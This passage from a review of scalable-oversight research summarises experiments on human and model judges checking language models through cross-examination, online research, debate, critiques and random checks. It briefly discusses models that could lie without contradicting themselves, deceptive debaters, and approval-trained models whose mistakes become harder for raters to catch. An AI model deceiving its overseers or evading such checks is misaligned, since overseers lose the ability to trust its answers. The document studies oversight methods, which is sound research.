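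A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time with an assigned consultant, and as often as the model is with an open one. The latter accuracy is the deference baseline. A scheme that beats ordinary consultancy may therefore still do worse than accepting the model's answers.

### What the judges already knew

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people question a model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which has exam-style questions, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. On both, people who could question the model did better than either the model or people alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which the researchers thought had helped.

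Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

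That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one catches an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If the person instead uses a model's answers on the rest, and the model is right 65% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer, the combined score is 79% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65). But if the model already knows everything the person knows, the combined score is no higher than the model's.

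The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, because hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear on QuALITY, so something else may explain the gain there.

### A tutorial in cross-examination

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each of 192 online participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and people working alone were right 55% of the time. The model was GPT-3.5, though parts of the paper refer to it as GPT-4. When the researchers asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

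Everyone first took a tutorial, which typically lasted 18 minutes. It warned them that the model was usually right but sometimes made things up, and that it was reluctant to contradict itself. It then taught them to cross-examine it:

- reset the conversation to clear the model's memory, then ask again and compare the answers
- ask about specific facts before asking for help with the whole question
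- ask for an explanation, then reset and quiz the model on facts from it
- turn each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question

Participants also practised expressing their confidence as a probability. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong.

After questioning the model for about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. These figures imply that they agreed with about 82% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones (d′ of about 0.6). Someone who ignored the model and stayed at 55% accuracy would have had a d′ of 0.25, so the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

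However, not all of this was skill. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer when the participant asked, despite having got it wrong earlier. In another 12, participants had made a lucky mistake, learned nothing useful, already known the answer or looked it up against the rules. In the remaining 40, they had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Cross-examination therefore worked as the tutorial intended in about a fifth of all the occasions when the model had been wrong.

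Half the participants also read the model's argument for each answer before asking questions. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their starting accuracy was not significantly larger than the other group's. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments clearly helped on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the four-point gap would correspond to about 16 points on these.

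People who had read both arguments generally moved less towards the model's answer, which suggests they were more cautious. This did not noticeably reduce their accuracy when the model was right, but their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group scored better because it placed more confidence in a model that was right three times out of four.

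Everyone took the tutorial, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. The tips came from strategies that Bowman's participants had used, and nobody had tested whether those strategies worked.

The researchers varied whether participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference, and nobody earned it. One person came close, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but mostly by holding long conversations that gave the model more chances to reconsider. Looking for contradictions would also fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or could lie without contradicting itself.

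### Checking the model's answer online

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited more committed participants and let them consult outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's argument for the option it chose, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

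Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For one Lojban translation, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had translated as "cry". The lists did not help, as participants scored 73% with them and 74% without them. However, specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would steer a non-expert in a useful direction, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of mediocre guidance.

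Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Accuracy varied much less among the 106, probably because they tended to adopt GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show whether good researchers do better without AI.

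The most worrying result is that people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who verifies a few of them may become more confident in the conclusion.

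The instructions may have contributed, because they told the first 67 participants to use any spare time to verify specific claims in the AI's answer rather than look for evidence against it. Another possible explanation is that questions that mislead a language model also have misleading information about them online. To separate this effect from confirmation bias, researchers could track how confidence changes on the same questions among people who never see the model's answer.

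Every participant had already completed a small version of the task, and the researchers had selected people who did it conscientiously. Like the first experiment, this one had no untrained comparison group. The research lists came closest to a randomised test of instruction in either experiment, but each list suggested what to look up for one question instead of teaching people how to investigate an answer.

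### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In debate, an opponent does some of this investigating for the judge. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were people, but the researchers found no benefit when the debaters were language models.

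*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY questions about old science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. For each argument, the software generated 16 versions and picked the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, so debaters could quote selectively but could not get an invented quotation verified.

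| Shown to the judge | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and possible answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people. The 60% baseline comes from a later test on 24 other questions, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate.

Judges could also tell when they were likely to be right. Accuracy rose to 94% among the roughly two-thirds of debate verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident.

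A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so asking a model directly would have been slightly more accurate than holding a debate. But that works only if the model answers honestly, and debate is meant for situations in which the overseer cannot assume that it will. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters came from models already trained to be honest, and that debate may not work with deceptive ones.

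### How the debate judges learned the job

Khan and colleagues prepared their judges more thoroughly than most researchers in this field. They began with 30 fluent English speakers whom a recruitment company had vetted for reasoning ability. During a week of training, each person judged 24 practice questions, split equally among four versions of debate and consultancy, and saw the right answer after each one. The researchers took the practice questions from easier magazine articles to test whether judges could learn on easy questions with known answers and then handle harder ones without them, much as real overseers of very capable models would have to.

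The candidates then judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers dropped those in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and those who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They did not select judges by accuracy, though ranking the candidates by accuracy gave much the same order. The remaining judges spent one to two hours on an online game that teaches people to give realistic probabilities. They also judged several more batches of questions before the main test, while the researchers refined the debates.

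The effects of training and selection can't be separated here. The 88% may reflect the practice, the removal of weaker judges, the remaining judges' original ability or the quality of the debates. The ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy is more reliable because the same people judged both, but it might have been larger or smaller with untrained judges.

The errors give some idea of how much more training could achieve. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts and recorded one or more causes for each. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which was the most common cause. In 25%, the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence. Accidental clicks, bad logic and misleading intuitions accounted for a few more. Together, the judges' own mistakes account for at most 36% of wrong verdicts in debates,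 so training that eliminated them all would reduce the error rate only from 12% to about 8%.

Consultancy demanded more of judges than debate did. In 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Better questions might help, but a judge who gets no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In debate, letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because each debater already had a strong incentive to present evidence the other left out.

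Model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters. These results are encouraging for debate because there is evidence that training a model to win approval can make its mistakes harder for raters to catch. But the judges relied heavily on verified quotations, and many real disputes have no short text that settles them.

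### Debates about unfamiliar discoveries

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment without hidden text. The experiment tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so practice on earlier debates cannot explain the results.

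Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate looks larger partly because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had ignored the debate and guessed again, their accuracy would probably still have risen towards 50%. The reported percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

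Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read it, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across both sets of people, however, about 61% were right after reading a debate, which is better evidence that debates help than the first group's result alone. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterward. Combining individual verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote worked better, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

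The title overstates the contrast with model judges. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance, and several other models' accuracy hardly changed. Most of these models already knew far more about the topics than the human participants did, so they had less to gain. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the other half. Under these instructions, debate significantly helped two of the five commercial models.

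These results do not show that debate works better than trusting a good model. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any scheme had outperformed open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not provide such a result, because it compared debate with a consultant that defended an assigned statement.

Debate experiments also usually hide the model's own answer from the judge. In practice, the judge may know or guess it. For example, someone deciding whether a successful system is safe will already know that the system's answer is yes, and may listen to the debate with that answer in mind.

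### What model judges reveal about checking a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers a clue about what judges might need to learn, though it tested only AI models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Unlike in ordinary debate, neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned position.

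The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. These pairings differed from the other two in that the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic joined. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

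Most of the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. If a critic claims that a program fails when the input is an empty list, for example, a judge can test the claim by running the program on one. Model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although they sometimes report problems that don't exist. A lesson in testing a critic's claims would be easy to design and evaluate, but the experiment cannot show whether it would help people.

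### The skills that judges need

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out mathematically what a person must do to question a single model safely. Their judge accepts a claim only after the model passes a series of checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the model replies. Questions that only make the explanation clearer do not count as evidence.

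A model might claim that a conference schedule satisfies 20 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If five are broken, a judge who checks one at random will find a problem 25% of the time. Ten such checks would all pass only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If just one is broken, all ten would pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the judge would need many more random checks or would do better to check all 20.

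Human error limits how many checks are worthwhile. If the judge carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and any mistake causes a rejection, a perfect schedule has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing ten checks. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can succeed where one large check would be too demanding, if splitting the work makes each part easy enough. They have not tested this with people, and an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) gives reason for caution. People who each saw one step of an argument could spot some flaws, but their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

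The schemes therefore call for different skills, and researchers have tried to teach only some of them.

| Scheme | What the judge must be able to do | Instruction in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one model | Ask questions that would expose a mistake, and notice contradictions | An 18-minute tutorial for everyone |
| Researching a model's answer | Look for evidence against it as well as for it | Lists of research questions for half the participants, with no benefit |
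| Debate | Compare evidence, notice points left unanswered and give a realistic level of confidence | 24 practice questions with feedback and a probability game, for everyone |
| Answer with a critique | Test the critic's claims instead of taking its word | None, since the judges were models |
| Random checks | Choose checks that the model cannot predict, and carry them out accurately | None, since no people took part |
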